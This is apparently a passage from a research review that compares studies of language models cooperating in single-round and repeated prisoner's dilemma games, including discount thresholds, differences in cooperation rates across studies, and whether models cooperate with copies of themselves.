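All the large rises in cooperation come from comparing a single round with a repeated game. The two studies that included a repeated game with δ below δSPE, one of GPT-3.5 and one of the six models in 2025, found almost no rise. Those models are older, so the difference could reflect progress. But in Pal and colleagues' trials, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also cooperated fully at the threshold, δ = 0.5, which suggests the choice of games also matters. Testing a particular model in a repeated game with a δ of 0.1 or 0.3 would settle this for that model.

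There are almost no results for the middle class of games, where moderate concern for the partner should show most clearly. None of these studies tested the newest models in the table, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on those games, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

Even in the simplest class, the cooperation rate varies between studies. In a single round, GPT-4o cooperated 0% of the time in Pal and colleagues' study, 22% or 31% in Zheng and colleagues' study, depending on the wording, and about half the time in CoopEval. The temptation g was between 1 and 1.17 in all three, so the payoffs can hardly explain the variation. The studies also used different model versions, randomness settings and answer formats. In CoopEval, models could submit probabilities instead of a move, and GPT-4o sometimes identified defection as dominant but still randomized to "stay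 unpredictable".

None of the studies reports telling a model that its partner was a copy, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether similarity encourages cooperation. In a single round of CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's should cooperate if it is more than 75% sure that their choices will match. With Pal and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold is 71%. Most of the newer models defected in both games, including when CoopEval paired them with themselves. Either they did not assume that the partner would choose as they did, or they did not treat this as a reason to cooperate.
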